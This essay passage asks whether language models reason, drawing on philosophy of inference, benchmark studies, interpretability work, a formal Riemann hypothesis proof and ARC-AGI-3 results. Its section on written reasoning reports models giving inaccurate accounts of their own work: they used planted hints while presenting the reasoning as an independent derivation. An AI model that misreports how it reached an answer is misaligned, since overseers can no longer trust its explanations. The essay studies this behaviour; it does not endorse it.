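Suppose 100 marbles stand for the mornings in the weather example. The 50 large marbles are cloudy mornings, the 50 small ones are clear mornings, and 30 of the large ones are red to show that it rained. If we shake them in a sieve that lets the small ones through, 50 marbles remain and 30 of them are red. The share of red marbles has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, just as the probability of rain does when we see clouds. But the sieve has not inferred anything about the weather, and it would sort the marbles the same way if they stood for something else.

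The sieve conforms to a rule, meaning that its behaviour fits the rule, but following a rule takes more. The philosopher John Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, mentions the childish game of not stepping on the lines in the pavement. A passer-by might miss every line by luck, but a child playing the game shortens a step because there is a line ahead. A child who is following the rule can still break it by misjudging a step. Similarly, a pupil who adds 67 and 58 and gets 115 is following the rule of addition, but badly. So neither coherent nor incoherent answers prove whether a model is reasoning.

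This difference matters to premises 3 and 4 because both use the word "follow". Most of the evidence for premise 3 shows only that models roughly conform to the rules of probability. If premise 4 requires only conforming, it implies that the sieve reasons, so it is false. If it requires more, premise 3 needs more evidence.

### The taking condition

In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Paul Boghossian (2019) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought helps cause the second, but the man is not inferring one from the other. According to Boghossian, this is because he doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering. Under the taking condition, a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason.

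The condition would explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but we can't see that it does without a proof. The condition also distinguishes deductive reasoners, who take their premises to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive reasoners, who take theirs only to make it more probable.

Boghossian's main reason for the condition is responsibility. We criticise people for reasoning badly, but not for the thoughts that happen to occur to them, and he thinks this makes sense only if reasoning is something people do. He argued in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) that machines do not infer in this sense, because if anyone is responsible for a machine's conclusions, it is its designers or users.

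Jaynes's policeman seems to be a counterexample, because he decides at once that the man is dishonest and never considers whether the evidence supports this. Boghossian would reply that the taking can be tacit. People learning to use a phone follow the instructions deliberately. Later they unlock it with their minds on other things, but the instructions still guide them, and they recall the instructions when something goes wrong. This is plausible for the policeman, who could explain himself if asked. However, it makes the condition harder to test, because the main sign of a tacit taking is how someone responds when challenged, and a machine might respond the same way.

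### Carroll's tortoise

In a dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, raised a problem for any account of this kind. The tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the tortoise to accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal. The tortoise first asks him to write down another premise, (C), that if premises A and B are true, Z must be true. It accepts C, but asks why it should then accept Z. Achilles has to add (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he has written about a thousand such steps and is no closer to getting the tortoise to accept Z.

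If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief that serves as another premise, the reasoner must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which adds another premise, and so on. At some point a reasoner has to move to the conclusion without consulting a further premise. For example, a computer database that contains "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet" will never produce "the streets are wet", however many sentences we add, unless some procedure operates on them.

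Boghossian answers that taking premises to support a conclusion can guide us without itself being a premise. For example, a tennis player intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, and this intention controls the stroke without any inference. He thinks that in basic cases we come to take premises to support a conclusion by simply seeing that they do.

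McHugh and Way (2016) reject this condition in *Against the Taking Condition*. They argue that the belief that fingerprints on a weapon support the butler's guilt itself seems to need inferring from something more general about fingerprints. They also worry that the condition is too demanding for children, who seem to reason before they have any concept of support. They accept only that people who infer *treat* their premises as supporting the conclusion, and would be irrational if they also denied that the premises support it. This weaker claim fits the policeman better and gives the tortoise no extra premise to ask for.

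### Dispositions and built-in rules

Broome replaces the taking with a disposition. On his account, a person follows a rule when they are disposed to act in a certain way and that way of acting seems right to them. Seeming right includes being ready to change one's mind if a check fails, and it is not a feeling. For example, someone who says that nine sixes are 54 can check the answer by subtracting 6 from 60, but someone who picks 125 as a random number has nothing to check.

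McHugh and Way (2018), in *What is Reasoning?*, object that this account counts too much as reasoning. Consider the rule that you should come to believe you hear trumpets if you believe that it is raining and that, if it is raining, the snow will melt. Broome would count anyone who derives the belief by following this rule as reasoning. McHugh and Way point out that a person could follow it while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. They add the requirement that reasoning must aim at arriving at fitting attitudes, which for beliefs roughly means getting things right.

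Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* seeks a definition of inference that psychologists can use. It defines an inference as a step from one thought to another that happens because of the structure of the thoughts, under a logical rule built into the mind. For example, the rule that leads from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" applies whatever A and B are about.

On this account, inference need not be conscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people read "if *p*, then *q*" for 2.5 seconds and then saw *p* for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made *q* easier for them to process. Showing *q* that briefly did not have the same effect on *p*. In Jaynes's terms, people seem to have unconsciously drawn the strong syllogism but not the weak one, so the experiment is evidence of unconscious deduction but not of unconscious plausible reasoning.

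Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also propose a test for telling inference from association. If you learned that bananas are really red and that you had been the victim of a prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. Associations do not respond to reasons in this way. Someone who got sick from eating poisoned fish may feel ill at the smell of that fish for years, even though they know the poison was to blame.

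### The functional view

A more permissive view is that reasoning is any process that reliably carries information from evidence to conclusions because of how its internal states represent the evidence. On this view, reasoning requires neither consciousness nor responsibility. Hilary Kornblith defends a view of this type, using the example of the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. When the plover learns that a particular animal is harmless, it stops pretending for that animal. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at lead pellets as if they were flies.

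Boghossian objects that the depressive's thoughts also interact because of their content. A functionalist can answer that he has the thought of suffering regardless of how much suffering there is, so the thought carries no information about how much there is. But people also reason badly, so the functionalist cannot require every inference to be reliable, only that the process that usually produces inferences is.

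The condition about internal states excludes Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a table. If bananas turned out to be red, someone would have to rewrite every entry that depends on their colour, whereas a reasoner could learn the fact once and use it wherever it applies. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) illustrates such use with the question of whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. Most people, and most recent language models, can answer it although nobody taught them the answer. They have to chain together things they learned separately, which the paper counts as reasoning. The sieve, by contrast, cannot use its result to answer another question, and only we connect its marbles with mornings.

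### Inference in perception

The flat images on our retinas are compatible with many arrangements of objects, but we see only one, usually the correct one. In 1867 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described this as unconscious inference. It is a hard case for accounts that require a reasoner to take the evidence to support the conclusion. Vision goes beyond its evidence, as induction does, but people who see a chair don't take the pattern of light to support the conclusion that a chair is there.

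Boghossian accepts psychologists' use of the word "inference" here, provided they still distinguish what a person is responsible for from what they are not. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after we have measured them. We can criticise people for still believing that the lines differ, but not for how the lines look to them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept unconscious inference but also exclude early vision, because its rules are not logical ones, whereas the functional view counts vision as inference.

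These verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because all sides can agree that the visual system extracts information from light and that the person does not choose how it does so. They disagree about whether that is enough to call the process "reasoning". Premise 1 does not settle this because it does not specify what counts as drawing a conclusion.

### The robot and the spam filter

Jaynes's robot comes close to meeting the taking condition. It stores a number for the plausibility of A and another for the plausibility of A given B. If the second is greater, the robot represents B as supporting A, and because of those numbers it raises the plausibility of A when it learns B. Boghossian would exclude the robot because it is not responsible for its conclusions. Broome's account requires a disposition to check, which Jaynes did not build in. However, his rule that every way of reasoning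 to a conclusion must give the same result would make a good check. The robot easily satisfies the functional view.

A Bayesian spam filter is a more limited case. Suppose it has found the word "prize" 20 times as often in spam as in other emails, so it multiplies the odds of spam by 20 whenever the word appears. This carries information from old emails to new ones, as the functional view requires. But if a school announces a raffle, the filter's owner understands at once that "prize" doesn't suggest spam in emails from the school. The filter adjusts only after the owner has marked some of those emails as not spam. By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test, it therefore only associates, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

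The filter also shows that the test needs care. Psychologists use the term "extinction" for the way an association fades when the two things it links stop occurring together, as when a dog repeatedly hears a bell without getting food. A good reasoner would also change its expectations. By Laplace's rule, the probability of food after ten bells with food is 11/12, and after another thirty without food it is 11/42, or about 0.26. So learning from repeated exposure doesn't show that a system merely associates. A better test is whether it can also learn from a single relevant fact.

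### Do language models only associate?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, apply the same test to language models. They first reject Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument that these models do not think because they would be rational if they did, and they are not rational. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an irrational thinker still makes inferences, though bad ones. But they suspect that language models, if they think at all, do so purely by association.

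Gottlieb and colleagues consider the ways in which people can change a model's behaviour. They argue that further training on text works like extinction. For example, a model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" once it has seen enough ordinary text. Training on human ratings works like rewards and punishments, and adjusting how randomly the program picks tokens does not act on any particular thought. Conversation looks much more like giving reasons. If a model is told that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it will say that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association, but they deny that the model is responding to reasons, because its beliefs would have to be in its parameters, and conversation leaves those unchanged.

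This last step is the weakest. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs, and people often reason from something they have just heard and will soon forget. A model's internal activity during a conversation could play the same role. In the flight experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues shifted the recommendations by inserting a different belief about the user into that activity, without changing the parameters. The argument shows at most that a model does not form lasting beliefs in conversation.

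In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models only appear to reason. In one example, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. A model generates two explanations, that he slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and labels slipping plausible. This looks like Peirce's abduction, but Floridi and colleagues say the model reproduces the form of explanations people have written. Their two main reasons are that the process inside the model is entirely random sampling from learned probabilities, and that the model neither understands its explanations nor checks them against the world.

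The first reason is weak. Randomness enters when the program picks a token, and developers can switch it off. Whether the network reasons depends on how it arrives at the probabilities. Calling it a token predictor does not settle that, just as calling a brain a mass of firing neurons does not show that its owner cannot reason. Gottlieb and colleagues also doubt that models infer, but they explicitly avoid the mistake of basing that doubt on such a description.

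The second reason is better, since a model that guesses when it does not know an answer has failed to check something. Floridi and colleagues say that adding tools for checking would only confirm their point, but people also rely on instruments and on each other. Floridi and colleagues also wrote that a language model "proves nothing". Less than a year later, a model at Anthropic found the operator that settled the invariant subspace problem. They could reply that producing a proof counts as proving something only if one understands it, but then they would no longer disagree with their opponents about what the model can do.

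Two other papers have weaker requirements. *Language and Thought* (2025) counts a system as reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects people reason about, without relying on memorisation alone. It concludes that large language models are the only AI systems that meet this standard. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) draws no meaningful distinction between reasoning and inference in these models, and favours measuring how well they infer under uncertainty.

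### What would count as evidence

A language model can write out its steps with "therefore" in all the right places, but those steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The written steps alone therefore don't satisfy any of the demanding accounts of reasoning, each of which suggests a better test.

| Account | Evidence that a language model meets it |
|---|---|
| Taking condition | An internal state represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, and removing it stops the model from drawing the conclusion |
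| Broome's disposition | The model finds an error that researchers have slipped into its steps, without a hint, and corrects its answer |
| Built-in rules | The same rule works on invented words, and one new fact changes every conclusion that depends on it |
| Functional view | The model is reliable on unfamiliar problems, and altering its internal record of the evidence changes its answers to match |

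Whether a model passes each of the four tests is a question of fact, and it could pass some and fail others. Two philosophers who agreed on every result might still disagree about whether the model reasons, but they would mostly be disagreeing about a word, unless they disagreed about responsibility. Von Neumann offered to build a machine that could do anything his critics could describe precisely, and the four tests describe things a machine might do. But whether a machine is responsible for a conclusion depends partly on whether it makes sense for us to blame it or demand better of it.

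Premise 4 is therefore true on the functional view if the system gives the right answers because of how it represents the evidence, and not by merely conforming, as the sieve does. On Boghossian's view, the premise is false of any machine we cannot hold responsible, however well it handles evidence.

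## Pattern matching and reasoning in language models

Many people who deny that language models reason say that the models only match patterns. By this they mean that the models answer by resemblance to training examples rather than by steps that would also work on unfamiliar cases. A child who has memorised the multiplication table and a child who can multiply both know that 7 × 8 is 56. To tell them apart, we have to ask for something outside the table, such as 37 × 48.

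If a model answers questions by their resemblance to its training text, rewording a question should change how often it answers correctly, even when the correct answer stays the same. The model should also tend to give common answers when the correct one is rare, and it should fail on problems whose form is rare in that text, however easy the steps are.

A careless reasoner makes similar mistakes, so a single error doesn't show whether a language model is reasoning. The objection that models merely match patterns has force only if it means that they rely on surface resemblance, in words, names and numbers. The problems 37 × 48 and 7 × 8 are also alike in that both are multiplications. A network that treated problems as alike whenever the same procedure solves them would have to recognise which procedure applies, and that is hard to distinguish from reasoning.

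### Language models as Markov kernels

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (November 2025) states the objection mathematically. A language model can take in at most some fixed number of tokens, *L*. For any input *x* within this limit, the model gives each continuation *y* a probability, written κ(*y* | *x*). Mathematicians call this assignment of probabilities a Markov kernel. If the next symbol depends only on the last *L* symbols, the process is a Markov chain of order *L*.

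The paper then defines two measures of how logical a kernel is. The first compares the model's predictions for two inputs with the same logical content. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a sum a probability of 0.9 and a wrong answer 0.1, and after we change a name in the question it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The total variation distance between these predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.3. A logical kernel would keep this distance below some small number ε. The second measure applies to rules of inference. Whenever *y* follows from *x* by the rule, the kernel should satisfy

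$$\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for some small δ. The paper argues that nothing in the design of a language model or its training objective forces ε or δ to be small. Training on text reproduces regularities in that text, and where a model's output is logical, this is because the data were. This is why the paper prefers to speak of inference instead of reasoning.

A language model can be correctly described as a Markov kernel, but that doesn't rule out reasoning. The state is everything in the model's window, including any steps it has already written, not just the last few words. Even GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10^4,814 different full windows. No one could store a prediction for each, so the network has to compute predictions from its parameters, and calling it a kernel doesn't specify how. A Markov process can also carry out logic, as when a computer with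 a fixed amount of memory runs a proof checker. The computer is a Markov process because its next state depends only on its present state.

A language model lacks the guarantee that a proof checker provides, but so does a person. The argument also fits later training less well than training on text, because when developers reward correct solutions to mathematical problems, they push the model towards valid conclusions, not merely common ones.

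The second measure also has a flaw. "It is raining and it is cold" implies both "it is raining" and "it is cold". A model's probabilities for what comes next cannot add up to more than 1, so it cannot give both continuations more than 1/2, and even a perfect logician would fail the test. The measure works only for questions with a single correct answer, and in plausible reasoning the right probability is often far from 1. The first measure is more useful because it is Jaynes's requirement that the same information should lead to the same plausibilities. Experiments are needed to determine how far real models depart from it.

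### Common answers to uncommon questions

McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested whether GPT-4 does better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was improbable. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people have long used on the internet to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

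Bayes's theorem helps to explain the errors. Suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the evidence so far favours a rare word over a common one by 3 to 2. If the common word appears 20 times as often in text, the posterior odds favour it by 20 × 2/3, or about 13 to 1. This would be a good way to read a smudged word. In a cipher, however, every letter is legible, and correct decoding determines the word whatever the prior. GPT-4 seems to have inferred a plausible word when it could have deduced the answer.

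Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy then had GPT-4 write out its decoding letter by letter. Accuracy still ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was. It also fell as the shift required more counting through the alphabet, as we would expect of someone who follows the procedure and occasionally slips. They concluded that the model combined memorisation with noisy reasoning. Later in 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the cipher test with o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's models trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. It decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but accuracy still depended on probability.

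### Small kiwis

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a test of whether models really solve the school arithmetic problems on which they score well. They turned 100 problems from a popular collection into templates, then produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. The best models' scores barely fell, with GPT-4o scoring about 95 per cent on both the original problems and the new versions.

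Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected to some of the conclusions that people drew from this. A model that answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability 0.8 will get 80 right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$$

Scores from 72 to 88 are therefore unsurprising, and that spread between versions is not evidence that the model depends on particular numbers. Some templates also allowed larger numbers than the original problems, which made the arithmetic harder.

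Another of the Apple tests added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic word problems, and its results are harder to explain away. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of the weakest models by more than 60 percentage points and that of o1-preview by about 17. The mistake is partly defensible, because people who set exams rarely mention a detail for no reason, but someone who had pictured the pile of fruit would still have counted the small kiwis.

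Models that have since solved research problems in mathematics seem unlikely to fail in this way, although success on hard problems doesn't rule out odd failures on easy ones. Wording still affects some recent models. In Potash's experiment of October 2026, GLM 5.3 gave different probabilities when the same question was reworded.

### Towers of discs

In 2025 another team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tried puzzles that they could make longer without changing the method of solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves all but the largest to the third peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ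 − 1 moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* compared models that write long chains of reasoning with similar models that don't. On short puzzles the ordinary models did about as well. On medium ones the chains of reasoning helped, and beyond a certain length every model failed completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. Near the length at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

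Small slips can produce a sudden collapse that looks damning, even when a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time.

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of making no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically none |

Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in 4,095 moves written from memory, so we cannot tell from a failure on a long puzzle whether a model lacks the method or applies it imperfectly. Claude solved the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, and this is stronger evidence for pattern matching. The Apple researchers suggested that examples of the river-crossing puzzle are scarcer on the internet.

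Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen pointed out that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that the larger river crossings had no solution, so the test had penalised models for failing at impossible tasks. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, the models wrote one. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the program is in many textbooks and a pattern matcher could easily reproduce it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran the tests and found that each side had been right about one puzzle. With solvable river crossings, a model succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but it still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time.

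In late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues got a small OpenAI model through all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi without an error. They gave it the current position and the rule for choosing a move, asked for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer was far enough ahead in votes. The surrounding program kept track of the position, so the model only had to apply a stated rule to a new case, which it did reliably enough for voting to remove the remaining errors.

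In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames the Apple results on a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks newer models have only pushed the limit further out. Testing models on increasingly long puzzles, without telling developers the lengths, might distinguish between these explanations.

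### Looking for steps inside the network

Researchers can also look inside the network for a procedure. The clearest results are from small networks with simple tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised these and did badly on the others. After much more training on the same pairs, it got nearly all the others right.

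They found out how. The network turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. It combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. A single value of *w* would leave near ties between answers, so the network uses several. When the researchers deleted the components for these values, the network could no longer add.

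This network began as something like Block's lookup table and ended with a method that works for sums that were not in its training examples. Learning only from examples therefore doesn't prove that a network only matches them. The method still covers only the numbers the network can take as input, whereas a pupil who understood clock arithmetic could also apply it to a clock with 200 hours.

Language models are hard to analyze, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The researchers found a learned path linking "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", but they also found internal activity that represented Texas and helped produce the answer. When they replaced this activity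 with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to reasoning on the functional view, because the model used an intermediate conclusion to reach another.

In the same study, Claude added 36 and 59 by combining two paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as people do on paper. That explanation resembled the training text, unlike the method it had used. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases show what a language model can do internally, but not how often it does it.

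### Do the written steps produce the answer?

If a model's explanation of a simple sum can be wrong, the pages of reasoning that current models write before they answer may also be unreliable. Quanta Magazine reports several experiments on such reasoning. Kambhampati's group trained models on a formal task with traces of the steps towards each solution, and found that the models did no worse when wrong or irrelevant traces replaced the correct ones. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could replace readable steps. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley examined leading open models on mathematical questions and found that 30 to 60 per cent of their steps had hardly any effect on the answer.

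In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how honestly language models explain their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. When the reasoning left out the hint, it looked like a derivation of an answer that the model had in fact taken from the hint.

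Kambhampati argues that models do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He compares the steps they write to mumbling to jog one's memory, and says their literal meaning matters little.

These results count strongly against reading the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer, but less against the claim that it reasons. If a model can replace its steps with dots and still find the answer, the computation must be happening in the network's internal activity, with each dot allowing another pass. In the finding about useless steps, 40 to 70 per cent of the steps still had a larger effect, and a mathematician's rough notes also contain many lines that could be crossed out. People's reports of their own thinking aren't always reliable either. In an experiment from 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked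 shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right and then praised its quality.

Defenders of the taking condition have more reason to worry, since it requires a reasoner to draw the conclusion *because* the premises seem to support it. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that training by reward probably gives models little incentive to describe their thinking faithfully. A correct answer earns the reward whether or not the written steps describe how the model reached it.

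### A proof that was not in the training text

The most direct reply to the pattern-matching objection would be a correct answer that nobody had ever written down. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is

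$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{\text{primes } p}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The product on the right connects the function to the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, and the hypothesis is that wherever the extended function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. If true, the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given point can be from its expected value.

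The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers spent the next day ruling out the ways such a proof could mislead. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Lean's public library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was this statement, not a weaker one. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof, and two of them have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of the nearly 1.5 million formal statements on which the main theorems depend, which also found no errors.

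The proof is correct, then, and Claude cannot have copied it, but that doesn't settle how much of it was Claude's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge says he decided to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

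His example shows the sort of contribution he means. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for systems built from polynomials. One argument, by Stepanov, counts how many times over a polynomial is zero at a point. This count has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For counting primes up to a given number, it suggested a chain whose length is the square root of that number. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

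Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both in the literature, and Claude noticed that the two arguments were similar in structure, though not in wording. Someone could still call this pattern matching. But if pattern matching includes seeing that a method from one field can do a job in another, it no longer contrasts with reasoning, and the label no longer gives a reason to expect failure on unfamiliar cases.

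The stronger doubt is about understanding. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) notes that no human has read all the code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, written with the help of models from three companies. Its second version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements that it does not prove. Claude may understand the proof better than its readers do, or it may have completed the proof without any overall picture, and the Lean file would look the same either way.

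### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on simpler unfamiliar problems. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can take certain actions. Nobody explains what the colours mean, what the actions do or how to win. People can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number a person needs. A score of 100 per cent means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human standard.

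ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026 the best models scored only 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on the benchmark's games. These scores seemed to support the pattern-matching objection, which predicts that models fail on unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one.

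The standard setup is the same for all companies' models. The model writes its own notes, and only those notes carry over from one move to the next. The adapted setup also carries over the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. With the adapted setup and at its highest effort level, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapted setup. The same model scored about 30 points lower on the standard one. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists scores above 97 per cent that month for the best models from Google and Anthropic.

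Three scores for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 25 public games give a rough idea of how much of this comes from the network. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the first two, and *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports the third.

| What surrounded the same network | Score |
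|---|---|
| Standard setup | 13.3% |
| Hidden reasoning kept, long history summarised | 38.3% |
| The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests it against past moves and plans with it | 95.35% |

The parameters were the same in every row. OpenAI explains that in the standard setup, the model had to work out the game again at each move, as if it had no memory of the previous minute. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore come from a failure of memory, and we should not read it as a limit on what the network can infer. The last row differs because the system's designers supplied a scientific method (guess a mechanism, test it, revise it), though the model still had to think of the mechanisms. Similarly, in earlier experiments with causal machines, language models did better once they had to list possible rules before testing them.

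GPT-6 Astra needed less help. It invented a shorthand for its notes on each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Gary Marcus, who has long criticised language models and argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed this as a vindication. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, adds that we don't know how robust the ability is, and expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Developers could also train on similar games once the public ones were out, so the form was more familiar in November than in March.

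### What the network contributes

A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce a token. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups a thousand times. Complexity theorists believe that no fixed-depth network can find the ball in one pass for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. If the network can write down the ball's position after each swap, every step is easy. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that intermediate steps make this type of network more powerful in this sense. Longer computation therefore lets a network apply what it has learned to problems it could not solve in one pass, provided it has learned how to do a single step.

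Training by trial and error gives the model practice at choosing steps that lead to correct answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model that it had trained in this way without any worked solutions. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 16 to 71 per cent. Yue and colleagues then tested whether such training teaches models anything new. They found that, with enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. Even a model that finds a solution in only 2 per cent of attempts will find it at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.99. In these experiments, trial and error mostly increased the frequency of good solutions that the original models could already produce but rarely did. Without such an increase, a model would probably never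 find a proof as long as Alpöge and Claude's.

A proof checker adds reliability. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of writing each step of a 1,000-step proof correctly, its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 1 in 10^2,000. If a checker rejects each wrong step as it comes, the model needs about 100 tries per step, or about 100,000 in total, which a computer can easily manage. We therefore can't learn much from a checked proof about how often the model makes mistakes.

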